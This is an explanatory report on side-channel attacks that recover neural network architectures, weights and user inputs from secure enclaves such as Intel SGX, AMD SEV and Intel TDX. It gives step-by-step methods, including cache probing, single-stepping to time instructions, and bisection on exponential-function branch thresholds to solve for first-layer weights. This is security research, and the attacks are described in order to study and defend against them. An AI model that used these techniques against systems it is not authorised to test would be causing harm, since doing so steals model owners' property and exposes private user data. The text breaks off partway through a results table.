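# Side-channel leakage of neural network weights, architectures and inputs from secure enclaves

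## What an enclave protects and what its host can still see

Side-channel leakage occurs when a computation reveals secret data through side effects, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses, rather than through its output. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a processor feature that encrypts and isolates a program so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator, cannot read it. Companies use enclaves to run neural networks on computers they don't own. Encryption prevents the machine's owner from reading the data directly, but the owner still controls when the program runs and which memory it gets, and can observe the effects. Researchers have used such observations to reconstruct parts of the networks inside enclaves and parts of the data that people sent to them.

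*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical case. A company has trained a network that finds diseases in radiological images. It has no data centre and wants to sell the service to hospitals through a cloud provider. The company regards the network as its most valuable property, and the hospitals must keep their patients' images private. Both have to worry about the provider, because its administrators might be dishonest or an intruder might control its software.

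### A layer and its three secrets

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Apart from the choice of symbols, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the usual formula for a layer:

f(x) = activation(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers that comes from the previous layer or, in the first layer, from the user. W is a matrix, or table, of weights, and b is a list of biases. The product Wx gives each unit of the layer, or neuron, a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, and b shifts that sum up or down. The activation function then applies a nonlinear change to the result. Without it, any chain of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias. A very common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias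 of 1, the input (2, 3) gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The input (2, 1) gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

Training finds W and b from example data, and inference runs the finished network on a new input. Most of the attacks on enclaves concern inference.

Such a service can hold three secrets. The architecture is the number, types, sizes and connections of the layers, which engineers fix before training starts. The weights, which here include the biases, are the numbers in W and b across all the layers. The inputs are whatever users send, such as an X-ray, a photograph or a question to a chatbot. Weights are worth stealing because they hold everything the network learned from costly data and computation, but opinions differ on whether the architecture needs protection. Grover and colleagues treat it as public, arguing that the number of layers and neurons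 reveals nothing about a patient's image. Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, count it as intellectual property in its own right, because a good design takes expertise and many expensive trials.

### What the processor encrypts

Three families of enclave appear in nearly all of this research. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and even the root user, the account with every administrative right, cannot read it. Intel has discontinued SGX on processors for personal computers but still supports it on its Xeon server chips. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) notes that vendors now market SGX on these chips for machine learning, among other uses. The host can normally see an SGX enclave's code, but not the secrets, which arrive after the code is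 loaded. The processor first produces a signed report of the loaded code, a step known as remote attestation, and the model's owner checks this report before sending the weights over an encrypted connection.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server, normally has full access to all of them. A confidential virtual machine blocks that access, and developers can move existing software into it without rewriting it. The original SEV of 2016 gave each virtual machine its own key for encrypting memory. A 2017 extension also protected the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. The current generation, SEV-SNP, adds integrity protection. AMD (2020) states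 the principle that a virtual machine reading one of its private memory pages must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

TDX aims at much the same protection. According to Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, data stay in clear text inside the processor package, and the processor encrypts them, with a key specific to that virtual machine, when they move out to main memory. The hypervisor no longer manages the virtual machine directly. It has to send its requests to the TDX module, a program that Intel signs and the processor shields. (Large networks mostly run on graphics processors, some of which now have a confidential mode of their own; the side effects described below arise in the main processor.)

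### What the host keeps

In all three designs, the host, meaning the operating system or hypervisor outside the enclave and whoever controls it, still schedules processor time, allocates physical memory, and carries all data to and from disks and networks. A cloud provider needs these powers to share machines among customers and stop a guest that misbehaves. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can regain control at any time, for example through a timer interrupt, and Cheng and colleagues assume that an adversary can interrupt a TDX virtual machine at any point.

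Memory management matters most for the rest of this report. Processors handle memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes (4 KB), and keep tables that record where each page is stored in the physical chips. With SGX and SEV-SNP, the host can change these tables to make a page temporarily unavailable, while with TDX it must ask the TDX module to do so. Data entering or leaving the enclave pass through shared memory that is not encrypted with the enclave's key, so the program inside has to encrypt its own traffic, as a web browser does.

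The standard attacker in this literature is the host. Spielman and colleagues give it root access and knowledge of the enclave's code, but no knowledge of the weights and no physical access to the machine. Park and colleagues also let the attacker submit queries at will and assume that it knows which software library runs the network, down to the version. For TDX, *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) assumes that the attacker fully controls the hypervisor and that the victim does not cooperate, and it too rules out physical access. *CipherSteal* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the host more access, letting it also tap the wires between processor and memory, where the data is encrypted. All four papers assume that the encryption holds, and attacks of this kind do not break it.

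### Four things the host can observe

The attacker collects observations in the order in which they occur, and the resulting record is called a trace. Four kinds of observation recur.

**Page faults.** The host can track which memory pages an enclave uses by making them unavailable. When the program next needs one of those pages, the processor stops it and reports a fault to the host, which records the page, restores it and lets the program continue. Spielman and colleagues trace this channel to Xu, Cui and Peinado, who called it a controlled channel and used it to extract text and images. For example, the ReLU code that Grover and colleagues examined compares each number with a threshold and then follows one of two paths, only one of which touches a certain page. By seeing whether that page faults, the host learns which path the program took, and so whether the neuron's value was kept or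 set to zero. The host learns exactly which page was used but not the position within it, and repeated uses of the same page in a tight loop look like a single use because the processor caches the page's location. Hornetz and colleagues found that TDX does not remove the channel. A hypervisor can use the TDX module to block and unblock ranges of memory, which is a legitimate management function, and it receives a report of each blocked page the virtual machine then tries to use.

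**Cache state.** A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes. A page contains 64 such lines, so an attacker can locate memory accesses more precisely by watching the cache than by watching pages. In a method called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long that data takes to load again. A slow load means the victim has pushed that line out. If a program looks up a secret number between 0 and 255 in a table of four-byte entries, the table fills 16 cache lines, and an attacker who knows which line the program touched has cut the possibilities from 256 to 16. Hornetz and colleagues tested their cache techniques for TDX on a table of this kind, in an old implementation of the AES cipher that researchers keep as a benchmark because it leaks. Other programs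 also disturb the cache, and ordinary cache measurements are known to be very noisy.

**Instruction timing.** The host can also interrupt an enclave after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. SGX-Step, an open-source research tool, does this by setting the processor's timer, so an attacker can count or time the instructions. Spielman and colleagues illustrate the counting with a loop that walks through a piece of text to find its length. The loop's code is all in one page and the text is in another, so page faults reveal only that the loop ran. Single-stepping reveals how many rounds it made, and therefore how long the text is.

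A division takes longer than an addition, but most instructions finish within a few processor cycles and the measurements fluctuate, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from a single duration. Park and colleagues therefore use long series of durations, which form patterns typical of particular functions. Instruction counts are more dependable than timings because a marker in the page tables shows, after each interrupt, whether an instruction completed, and the attacker can discard the steps in which none did.

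Some hosts can read ciphertext, the encrypted form of data, even though they cannot decrypt it. AMD (2022) explains what they might learn from it. SEV encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks and mixes each block's address into the calculation, so a value always produces the same ciphertext at a given address but different ciphertext at other addresses. If the host knows that a location held 0 and later sees the same ciphertext there, it can tell that the location holds 0 again. If the host knows that the program has just written to a location and the ciphertext has not changed, it can tell that the program wrote the same value again.

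Whether a host can read an enclave's ciphertext depends on the product. AMD's 2020 design let the hypervisor read a guest's encrypted memory. Hornetz and colleagues report that on TDX such a read returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, and Park and colleagues write that even root cannot read SGX ciphertext, which leaves physical methods such as tapping the memory bus. The ciphertext side channel depends on the values a program writes, while the other three (page faults, cache state and instruction timing) depend on what the program does and where in memory it does it.

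### Neighbouring attacks that need something else

Page faults, cache state and instruction timing are microarchitectural side channels, which arise in the processor's shared internals and can be exploited without a probe, whereas physical attacks need one. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) recovered the weights of convolutional networks from the electromagnetic emissions of Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers that a customer can physically handle. Such attacks are a more serious threat to products sold in shops than to a guarded data centre. Power is a borderline case because some Intel processors have a built-in energy meter that software can read, so an attacker needs no probe. According to Park and colleagues, Intel now blurs those readings when SGX is switched on.

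Copying a model through its query interface requires no view of the machine whatever. The attacker sends many inputs, collects the answers and trains a second network to imitate them. An early method of this kind needed around 100 queries for each parameter, by the count of Spielman and colleagues, as well as the probabilities that the network attached to its answers. Services inside enclaves commonly return the bare answer, and in *HyperTheft* Yuan and colleagues judge that this brings the cost of copying close to that of training a new network from scratch. (Mathematical methods that manage with bare answers do exist, but for small ReLU networks.)

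Many online chat services also leak information through their response times. They store intermediate results and reuse them when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, which makes the reply start sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer can use this difference to guess other customers' prompts piece by piece. The attacker needs an account and a way to measure response times, but no control of the host. Eavesdroppers who study the size and timing of encrypted network packets are also outsiders. An enclave on the server prevents neither attack, but that isn't a flaw in the enclave.

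### Data-oblivious code

Cryptographers have for years countered channels that reveal instructions and addresses by writing data-oblivious code, in which neither the instructions executed nor the memory addresses accessed depend on secret values. Spielman and colleagues name two patterns that a developer has to avoid when x depends on a secret: `array[x]` and `if(x) func()`. The first reveals x through the address accessed, and the second through whether the function's instructions run.

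Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers involves neither pattern. Two nested loops run through the rows and columns, read every weight in a fixed order, and perform one multiplication and one addition for each. They do this whether a weight is 0.5 or −1 and whether or not the X-ray shows a tumour. ReLU can leak information if a programmer writes it as "if the number is negative, set it to zero". But processors offer a conditional move, an instruction that always executes and either replaces a value or leaves it as it was. If both values are in registers, the instruction touches no memory, and a host that watches pages or cache lines sees the same thing in both cases. Grover and colleagues built their defence on this instruction.

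However, obliviousness is a property of the machine code, not of the formula or the source code, because a compiler that optimises for speed may add or remove branches.

### The argument for relying on the enclave

If inference is naturally data-oblivious, an enclave might be all the protection a network needs. Yuan and colleagues report this as the prevailing belief, about weights in *HyperTheft* and about inputs in *CipherSteal*, and dispute it in both. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

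1. Inference runs the same instructions on the same addresses, whatever the secrets are.
2. The host sees only instructions, addresses and timing.
3. So the host learns nothing secret.

The claim about fixed instructions and addresses has real support. Grover and colleagues point out that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the computation in many modern networks, and that its memory accesses do not vary with the input. They list ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring numbers) as exceptions, and argue that these are so regular that a tool can find and repair them automatically. In their account, a neural network is not oblivious by default, but engineers can make it so with modest overhead.

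The 90% figure also measures computation rather than secrecy. ReLU takes up very little of a network's running time, but it runs once for every neuron, so a branch that reveals one bit each time reveals a great many bits in a single inference. The list of exceptions may also be incomplete. Grover and colleagues judged two other activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, to be safe because their formulas contain no "if". But Spielman and colleagues found input-dependent branches in the library code that computes the exponential in those formulas.

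The claim about what the host sees omits ciphertext. Where a host can read encrypted memory, a program that runs the same instructions on the same addresses every time may still produce a trace that varies with its secrets. The conclusion also assumes, without stating it, that an instruction takes equally long whatever numbers it works on. Some x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, are slower with subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero, so identical instructions at identical addresses can differ in timing. AMD lists cache side channels as outside what SEV-SNP prevents and advises developers of sensitive code to account for them, so whoever writes the inference software is responsible for keeping its instructions and memory addresses independent of secrets.

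The argument fails for the architecture even if every one of these gaps is closed. Code can treat all weights alike and all inputs alike, but it cannot treat a large layer like a small one without doing unnecessary work. A layer that turns 100 numbers into 200 requires 20,000 multiplications, and one that turns 100 into 300 requires 30,000. Even when a loop runs the same way for all weights, its length depends on the layer's size. Different types of layer also call different functions, and Park and colleagues start from the observation that a network's architecture is inherently encoded in the order in which its program executes. An owner who has published the architecture loses nothing by this, but the first step does not help one who wants to keep it secret. The leak may also help an attacker recover the weights, because the method Spielman and colleagues use to do so assumes that the number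 of neurons in each layer and the activation functions are already known.

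## Recovering an architecture from the order and length of operations

Even data-oblivious code reveals the architecture, because each layer's type determines which function runs and its size determines how many times the loops run. A host that can tell the functions apart and count the loop iterations can reconstruct the network layer by layer. Researchers first did this with cache measurements on unprotected processors. Park and colleagues have since done it inside SGX with instruction timings.

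Nearly all the networks in these experiments are convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer slides a small square of weights, the filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue) and a filter covers all of them, so a filter three pixels wide has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the image. Each filter produces one channel of output, so a layer with 64 filters passes 64 channels to the next layer. Pooling layers shrink the channels, for example by keeping the largest number in each 2 × 2 square. The last few layers are usually fully connected, meaning they multiply their input by a full matrix of weights, as in f(x) = activation(Wx + b). To copy the architecture, an attacker needs the order of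 the layers and all of these sizes.

### Early attacks through the cache

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepRecon, an attack that recovers the order of a network's layers. The attacker is an ordinary program on the same machine, with no control over the host. It uses Flush+Reload, which works because operating systems keep a single copy of a library in memory for all the programs that use it. The attacker removes a line of the library's code from the cache, waits a moment, and times how long the line takes to load again. A fast load means another program has just run that code.

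The attack watched functions in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, each of which runs once for every layer of a given type. It needed only one inference. In counting the 62 operations in VGG19 and the 173 in ResNet50, two well-known image classifiers, it made about three errors or fewer on average. A simple classifier trained on such counts could tell 13 published networks apart with an average accuracy of 90%.

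Although the architecture leaked, Hong and colleagues found no way to recover the weights or inputs. They varied both while recording which lines of code ran, and TensorFlow's matrix multiplication ran the same lines every time. This supports the claim that inference performs the same operations whatever the secret values are, at least for matrix multiplication, the main operation, in TensorFlow.

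DeepRecon's counts do not include the sizes of the layers. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, obtained those from the matrix multiplications themselves. Fast libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, copy each block into a buffer and then multiply it. The block sizes are public or easy to find out, so an attacker who counts the copying and multiplying steps can estimate the size of the whole matrix. OpenBLAS, one of the two libraries they attacked, divides whatever is left after the full blocks equally between the last two rounds. This gives the formula

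rows = (rounds − 2) × P + 2 × (time of last round ÷ time of full round) × P

where P is the number of rows in a full block. For example, if P is 100 and the attacker counts five rounds, of which the last takes 0.6 times as long as a full one, the matrix has 3 × 100 + 2 × 0.6 × 100 = 420 rows.

The matrix sizes then give the layer sizes. Libraries commonly turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication by writing out each filter as one row. The matrix then has one row per filter, and the length of a row is the number of channels times the square of the filter's width. Yan and colleagues could also find the shortcuts in ResNet-50, which carry the output of one layer past several others and add it back later, because the extra addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication.

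The attack left some ambiguity. When a matrix was smaller than two blocks, the attack gave only a range, and requiring filter widths to be whole numbers narrowed that range. It could not distinguish a pooling layer from a stride of the same size, because both shrink the image equally. It left 16 candidate architectures for VGG-16 and 512 for ResNet-50 with OpenBLAS, and 64 and 6,144 with Intel's own library. Sixteen candidates are few enough for an attacker to train them all and keep the best. The initial number of candidates is less informative, because it depends on which networks one counts as plausible. For VGG-16, the 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy* gives more than 4 × 10³⁵, and the final published version (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) gives 5.4 × 10¹².

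Park and colleagues summarise two later attacks that also used the cache. In GANRED, from 2020, the attacker runs candidate layers and a neural network compares their cache traces with the victim's, one layer at a time from first to last. The method fails if the victim uses a setting that is not among the candidates. DeepCache, from 2024, targets networks that a specialised compiler has turned into stand-alone programs, and infers matrix sizes from the access patterns that the compiler's optimisations produce. A survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, credits DeepCache and Cache Telepathy with recovering parameters as well as architectures. However, Yan and colleagues claim only the architecture for Cache Telepathy, and Park and colleagues list DeepCache the same way.

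In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh attacked an accelerator, a chip built specially for neural networks, and worked out the architecture of a convolutional network from the addresses the chip accessed in its external memory. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, this works even when the model is encrypted, because encryption hides the stored data but not its addresses. However, the attacker must see the address and type of every memory access, which Hong and colleagues say requires physical access to the hardware.

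The cache attacks are harder to use against SGX enclaves. DeepRecon relies on Flush+Reload, which needs memory that the attacker and the victim share, and SGX does not let enclaves share pages with other programs. Prime+Probe does not need shared memory, but Cache Telepathy and GANRED apply it to the last-level cache, which all the processor's cores share. In many older processors this cache is inclusive, meaning that it holds a copy of everything in the cores' smaller private caches. If the attacker pushes the victim's data out of the shared cache, the data also disappear from the victim's private cache, and the attacker notices when the victim fetches them again. Park and colleagues point out that newer Intel Xeon processors have non-inclusive caches, where the victim can keep using its private copy unobserved. This is less of an obstacle for a malicious host, because it can run its own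 code on the victim's core and watch the private caches directly.

### From timings to functions

Park and colleagues single-stepped the enclave rather than relying on the cache. For each step, they recorded how long it took and which memory page the enclave was using. A run produced about four million timings on average.

The attacker first runs networks with known architectures in its own enclave, using the same library as the victim. SGX's debugging mode lets it record which instruction caused each timing. The attacker trains models on these labelled traces, then uses the models to interpret the victim's trace.

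Both sets of traces need cleaning, because a timer interrupt sometimes arrives late and one measurement covers two instructions. The attacker repeats the same inference and averages the results, using the page numbers to keep the runs aligned. For example, if the enclave spends three steps on a certain page in two runs but only two steps in a third, the third run has probably missed an instruction, so the attacker leaves it out of the average for that stretch.

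A neural network then assigns each timing to the function that produced it. The full trace is too long to process at once, so the network reads it in segments of around 500 instructions. Within a segment, it uses patterns that span more than 16 timings, because fewer than five in a row rarely form a distinctive pattern. Some functions produce similar patterns (many contain the same simple loop for copying values, for instance), so these were merged into groups. The function that computes the activation was split into a separate label for each type of activation, since ReLU and tanh take different paths through it. For Darknet, a small library written in C, this left 33 groups.

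The attacker next collapses consecutive repetitions, so that f1, f1, f1, f2, f2, f3 becomes f1, f2, f3. In Darknet, a short loop starts each layer in turn, and execution returns to that loop when the layer ends. The attacker counts these returns to find the number of layers and uses the functions between them to identify each layer's type. In the paper's example, a convolutional layer with ReLU might produce f1, f2, f3, the same layer with a different activation f1, f2, f4, and a fully connected layer f1, f5, f6, f7. If a misclassified function produces a sequence that matches no known layer, the attacker chooses the layer whose sequence matches after the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements.

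### From functions to loop counts

In Darknet, the order of the functions reveals little about sizes, so the attacker infers those from the basic blocks, or stretches of code without a branch, that run inside each function. For example, the sequence b1, b2, b3, b2, b3, b2, b3, b4 repeats b2 and b3 three times, which shows that a loop ran three times. If that loop handles one output of the layer per iteration, the layer has three outputs.

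The blocks themselves are hidden from the attacker, who has only the timings. Park and colleagues use a hidden semi-Markov model, a statistical model of a system that passes through unseen states and stays in each for some time. Here the states are blocks, and each lasts as many steps as it has instructions. In simplified form, the model scores a possible sequence of blocks q₁, q₂, …, qₙ as

b(q₁) × a(q₁, q₂) × b(q₂) × … × a(qₙ₋₁, qₙ) × b(qₙ)

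The factor b measures how closely the observed timings resemble the reference timings for that block. The factor a is zero if the program can never go from one block to the next, and otherwise it is the same constant for every pair, so a sequence that the code does not permit scores zero however well its timings fit. The standard Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence without trying all of them.

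TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, calls a small helper function for every multiplication in its convolution code. More instructions run between two calls when an outer loop advances than when only the innermost loop does. The attacker can therefore work out the filter size from the number of instructions between calls, without identifying any blocks.

### From loop counts to layer sizes

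Suppose a loop in the first layer runs once for each weight in a filter, and the attacker finds that it runs 27 times. The input is a colour image with 3 channels, so the filter has 27 ÷ 3 = 9 weights per channel. Filters are nearly always square, so this one is 3 × 3.

The stride is the distance the filter travels across the image divided by the number of moves it makes. Suppose the image is 29 pixels wide with no padding, and another loop count shows that the layer's output is 14 numbers wide. A filter 3 pixels wide travels 29 − 3 = 26 pixels from the left edge to the right. It stops at 14 positions, so it makes 13 moves, and the stride is 26 ÷ 13 = 2.

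With padding, the distance grows by the width of the border on both sides:

stride = (input + 2 × padding − filter) ÷ (output − 1)

padding = (stride × (output − 1) + filter − input) ÷ 2

The second formula is a rearrangement of the first, so each needs the other's result, and Park and colleagues don't explain how they solve for both. They also print the second formula without the brackets around "output − 1", which is almost certainly a misprint because it gives a padding of half a pixel in the example above. Requiring stride and padding to be whole numbers can narrow the choice to one realistic answer. Libraries usually round down when a filter does not fit exactly, but even with rounding, the next solution for an image of 29, a filter of 3 and an output of 14 is a padding of 7 with a stride of 3. Nobody would put a border of seven zeros around an image for a filter three pixels wide. Park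 and colleagues' program must resolve the ambiguity somehow, because it recovered stride and padding correctly for 96% of convolutional layers in Darknet.

The same method works for later layers, except that the number of channels is the number of filters in the previous layer. If a layer has 16 filters and the corresponding loop in the next layer runs 144 times, then 144 ÷ 16 = 9 and the next layer's filters are again 3 × 3. This calculation can also expose a miscount. An attacker who counted 15 filters instead of 16 would get 9.6, which is not the square of a whole number, and would know that one of the counts was wrong.

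### How accurate the reconstruction was

Park and colleagues ran the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-10700 processor. They reserved one core for the enclave and fixed its clock speed to reduce noise, both of which a malicious host can do. They generated 300 random networks for training, with ten traces each, and 100 more as victims, with fifty traces each. Every network followed one of 24 layer patterns and took its sizes from fixed lists.

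The attack found the correct number of layers in all 100 victim networks. On average, it correctly identified 97.3% of a network's layer types and settings in Darknet, 96.4% in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. Its lowest scores for a single network were 75.0%, 68.2% and 65.5%, respectively.

Layer types were easy to recover, with at least 96% of each type correct in Darknet and all correct in the other two libraries. Accuracy for sizes varied more, as the following table shows. A dash marks a setting that Park and colleagues do not report for that library.

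| Setting | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Filter width | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Output width of a convolution | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Stride of a convolution | 96% | – | 88% |
| Padding | 96% | 88% | 83% |
| Outputs of a fully connected layer | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Window and stride of max-pooling | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| Window and stride of average-pooling | – | 88% | 83% |

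Max-pooling settings are recovered least accurately in all three. In Darknet they affect only one function, whereas the size of a fully connected layer, for example, sets loop counts in six functions, so the attacker can check those counts against each other. A wrong pooling size isn't a serious obstacle, though, because only a few values are common and many of them would conflict with the size of the next layer.

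The victim networks followed the same rules as the training networks, so the averages apply to networks that resemble those the attacker has prepared for. Park and colleagues also tried two published networks that fit none of the 24 patterns. LeNet, a 1998 design for recognising handwritten digits, has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The attack identified all its layer types but got the sizes of one convolutional and one pooling layer wrong, and for two layers it could not choose between two candidates. In VGG-7, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, it recovered all the sizes and mistook one activation function. The method therefore worked outside its patterns with a few errors, but two small networks are not much evidence that it generalises.

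### Where the method might fail

The attacker has to know which library the victim uses, down to the version, and have the same machine code to analyze. Park and colleagues note that SGX allows an owner to keep a program's code confidential. Doing so would make the preparation harder but not impossible, because the popular libraries are open source and an attacker can compile likely versions and compare. For each new version, the attacker has to repeat the manual part of the analysis, which includes finding out which loop corresponds to which setting. Park and colleagues say this takes less effort than the first time, because versions tend to share most of their code.

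They also assume that the input image is square and that the attacker knows its size. This is a mild assumption for a service that accepts queries, since its users have to know what to send.

The size of the network is a more serious limit. The sample timings in the paper are around 9,000 processor cycles each, mostly because entering and leaving an enclave is slow. At 2.9 GHz that is about 3 microseconds, so four million steps take at least 12 seconds, and fifty repetitions take more than ten minutes. A network that needs a thousand times as many instructions would take about a week. Stepping only through selected parts of the program might save time, but Park and colleagues did not try this, and all their victims were small convolutional networks. They expect the method to work for other kinds of network, because the link between architecture and execution is general, and for SEV and TDX,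 where other researchers have also achieved single-stepping, but they did not test either prediction.

Removing secret-dependent branches offers little protection, because the attack recognises whole functions by their timing patterns, not by any particular branch. Measures that disrupt single-stepping are more promising, and Intel has designed one.

### What a stolen architecture is worth

Discovering that a company uses a publicly available network design, such as VGG or ResNet, can still help an attacker, partly because knowing the architecture helps with other attacks. Yan and colleagues list several that start from a known architecture, including methods for copying weights through queries and for testing whether a particular record was in the training data. Park and colleagues add that HyperTheft, which builds working copies of networks running in AMD's enclaves, is more accurate when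 the attacker knows the architecture.

Park and colleagues tested how much a reconstructed architecture helps an attacker make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause a network to misclassify them. An attacker without access to the victim's weights can train a substitute network and design changes that fool it. The resulting images are more likely to fool the victim too if the two networks are similar. The researchers made such images from 500 pictures of clothing. When the substitute had the architecture they had reconstructed for LeNet, 57.8% of the images fooled the real LeNet. The rate was 33.9% with fifty random networks as substitutes, and ranged from 2.0% to 34.0% with four well-known published networks. For VGG-7, the rate was 83.4% with the reconstructed architecture and 46.3% with the random networks.

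The reconstruction of LeNet was useful despite its errors, so an attacker does not need a perfect one. But the comparison probably overstates what the side channel contributes. LeNet is among the best-known published designs, and an attacker who had included it in a list of guesses would not have needed a trace. The published alternatives in the comparison, such as ResNet50, are far larger networks designed for larger images. The substitutes were also trained on the same public image dataset as the victim, whereas a company's training data would normally be secret.

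Identifying a published architecture can also lead an attacker to the weights. Many companies take a network that someone else has trained and released, keep most of its weights, and retrain only the last few layers. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who identifies such a network can download most of its weights. An attacker who also watches the training can count the layers that the program updates and work out how many the company left unchanged. With some of the company's data, the attacker could then train the remaining layers independently. Hong and colleagues demonstrated only the identification. If the full attack works, perfectly data-oblivious code would not protect the weights, because the attacker never has to observe them.

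An architecture that a company developed itself also has value without the weights, though estimates of a model's cost can be misleading as a measure of that value. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a cost of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, but that money goes toward training the weights, and a thief who has only the architecture would still have to spend it.

To hide the architecture, an owner has to make the program do unnecessary work. Hong and colleagues tried two ways against DeepRecon. They disguised the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks with extra layers and alternative paths, which raised the attack's errors from about 3 to about 28 and inference time from 17.9 to 24.0 seconds. Running a tiny second network alongside the real one caused between 1,283 and 2,211 errors, with a similar or somewhat larger delay. This decoy works because Flush+Reload reveals that some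 program has called a function but not which program. A host that single-steps one enclave knows which program's instructions it is timing, so a decoy in another process would not work against it. Extra layers inside the enclave would still appear in the trace as part of the network. But Park and colleagues observe that a disguised network often remains as accurate as the original, so an attacker who recovers it still has a working design, though a slower one.

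## Recovering exact weights from code that depends on values

An attacker who knows a network's architecture still lacks its weights. Exact recovery means estimating each weight to within a stated error, such as 1% of its true value. This is harder than making a functional copy, which only has to perform the same task. Matrix multiplication normally reveals little to the host, but many of the activation functions that follow it call general-purpose mathematical routines that take different code paths for different numbers. Spielman and colleagues used those paths to recover all the first-layer weights of a small network inside an SGX enclave.

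### How an exponential function reveals its input

Several activation functions use the exponential function eˣ. Sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Tanh, softplus, ELU and SELU also contain exponentials, as do softmax and GELU, which language models use.

Networks commonly store numbers in a 32-bit format that cannot hold anything larger than about 3.4 × 10³⁸. eˣ exceeds that limit when x is above 88.72, and is too small to distinguish from zero when x is below about −103.97. `expf`, the exponential routine in Intel's SGX library, checks for both cases and returns early in either. Spielman and colleagues counted 17 instructions when x was above the upper limit, 18 when it was below the lower one, and many more in between, where the routine has to calculate eˣ. The routine also treats numbers near zero differently, which makes 11 cases in all.

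The code of `expf` is on a different memory page from the code that calls it, so execution visits that page once per neuron, always in the same order. The host can count the instructions in each visit by watching the pages and single-stepping the enclave. A visit of 17 instructions means the neuron's weighted sum was above 88.72.

### From thresholds to weights

Consider a neuron with one input, whose weighted sum is wx + b. The attacker chooses x and wants to find w and b. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the activation function changes path when the sum crosses 1 and again when it crosses −1, and that the attacker sees these changes at x = 0.9 and x = −0.1. Then

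0.9w + b = 1

−0.1w + b = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = 2, and so b = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

The thresholds of `expf` are larger in magnitude, but the calculation is the same. This neuron would cross 88.72 at x = 44.76 and −103.97 at x = −51.585. Dividing the difference between the thresholds (192.69) by the difference between the inputs (96.345) again gives w = 2.

The attacker finds each crossing by bisection. They start with one input above the threshold and one below it, try the midpoint, use the instruction count to tell which side it falls on, and repeat with the half that contains the crossing. Each query halves the interval, so twenty queries shrink it by a factor of about a million.

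A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, counting the bias, so the attacker needs 12 equations. For each equation, the attacker sets ten inputs to small random numbers and bisects on the eleventh. The equations must involve at least two different thresholds. If they all used 88.72, a neuron with every weight at zero and a bias of 88.72 would satisfy them all.

The attacker first calibrates by setting one input to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, until the neuron passes one of the two outer thresholds. The weight is positive if the neuron passes the upper threshold and negative if it passes the lower one. The calibration also gives the bisection a starting point close to the crossing, which saves queries.

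The attack does not use the network's output, so an owner cannot stop it by withholding probabilities or even the result. The attacker must, however, be able to choose the inputs. For one neuron in the published log, the attack recovered the first weight as 0.14825567, and the true value was 0.14825566. With the other inputs near zero, that neuron passes the upper threshold only when the first input reaches about 600, a value real customers might never send. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that normalising or rounding inputs might block the fast search and leave only a slower, partial one.

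*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same combination of chosen queries and observed branches also works on decision trees in SGX and SEV.

### What the experiments recovered

The main test network predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons and used a plain exponential as its activation function, an unusual choice that made the leak easy to demonstrate. The next two layers had ten neurons and one neuron, both with ReLU. The attack targeted the first layer's 1,100 weights and 100 biases, just over half of the network's 2,221 parameters. The network ran in TensorFlow's library for microcontrollers, which suits SGX because it needs very little from the operating system.

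A second network, trained to multiply two numbers, had two layers of sigmoid neurons. For this network, the researchers used a leak in TensorFlow's own code instead of the one in `expf`. TensorFlow's sigmoid function returns 1 when the sum is above 16.62 and switches to a different formula below −9. The neuron with w = 2 and b = −0.8 would cross these thresholds at inputs of 8.71 and −4.1, so the attacker can use much smaller inputs than with the `expf` leak.

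The following table shows the errors in the recovered first-layer parameters after different numbers of bisection steps.

| Steps | 11 inputs: average error | 11 inputs: largest error | 2 inputs: average error | 2 inputs: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
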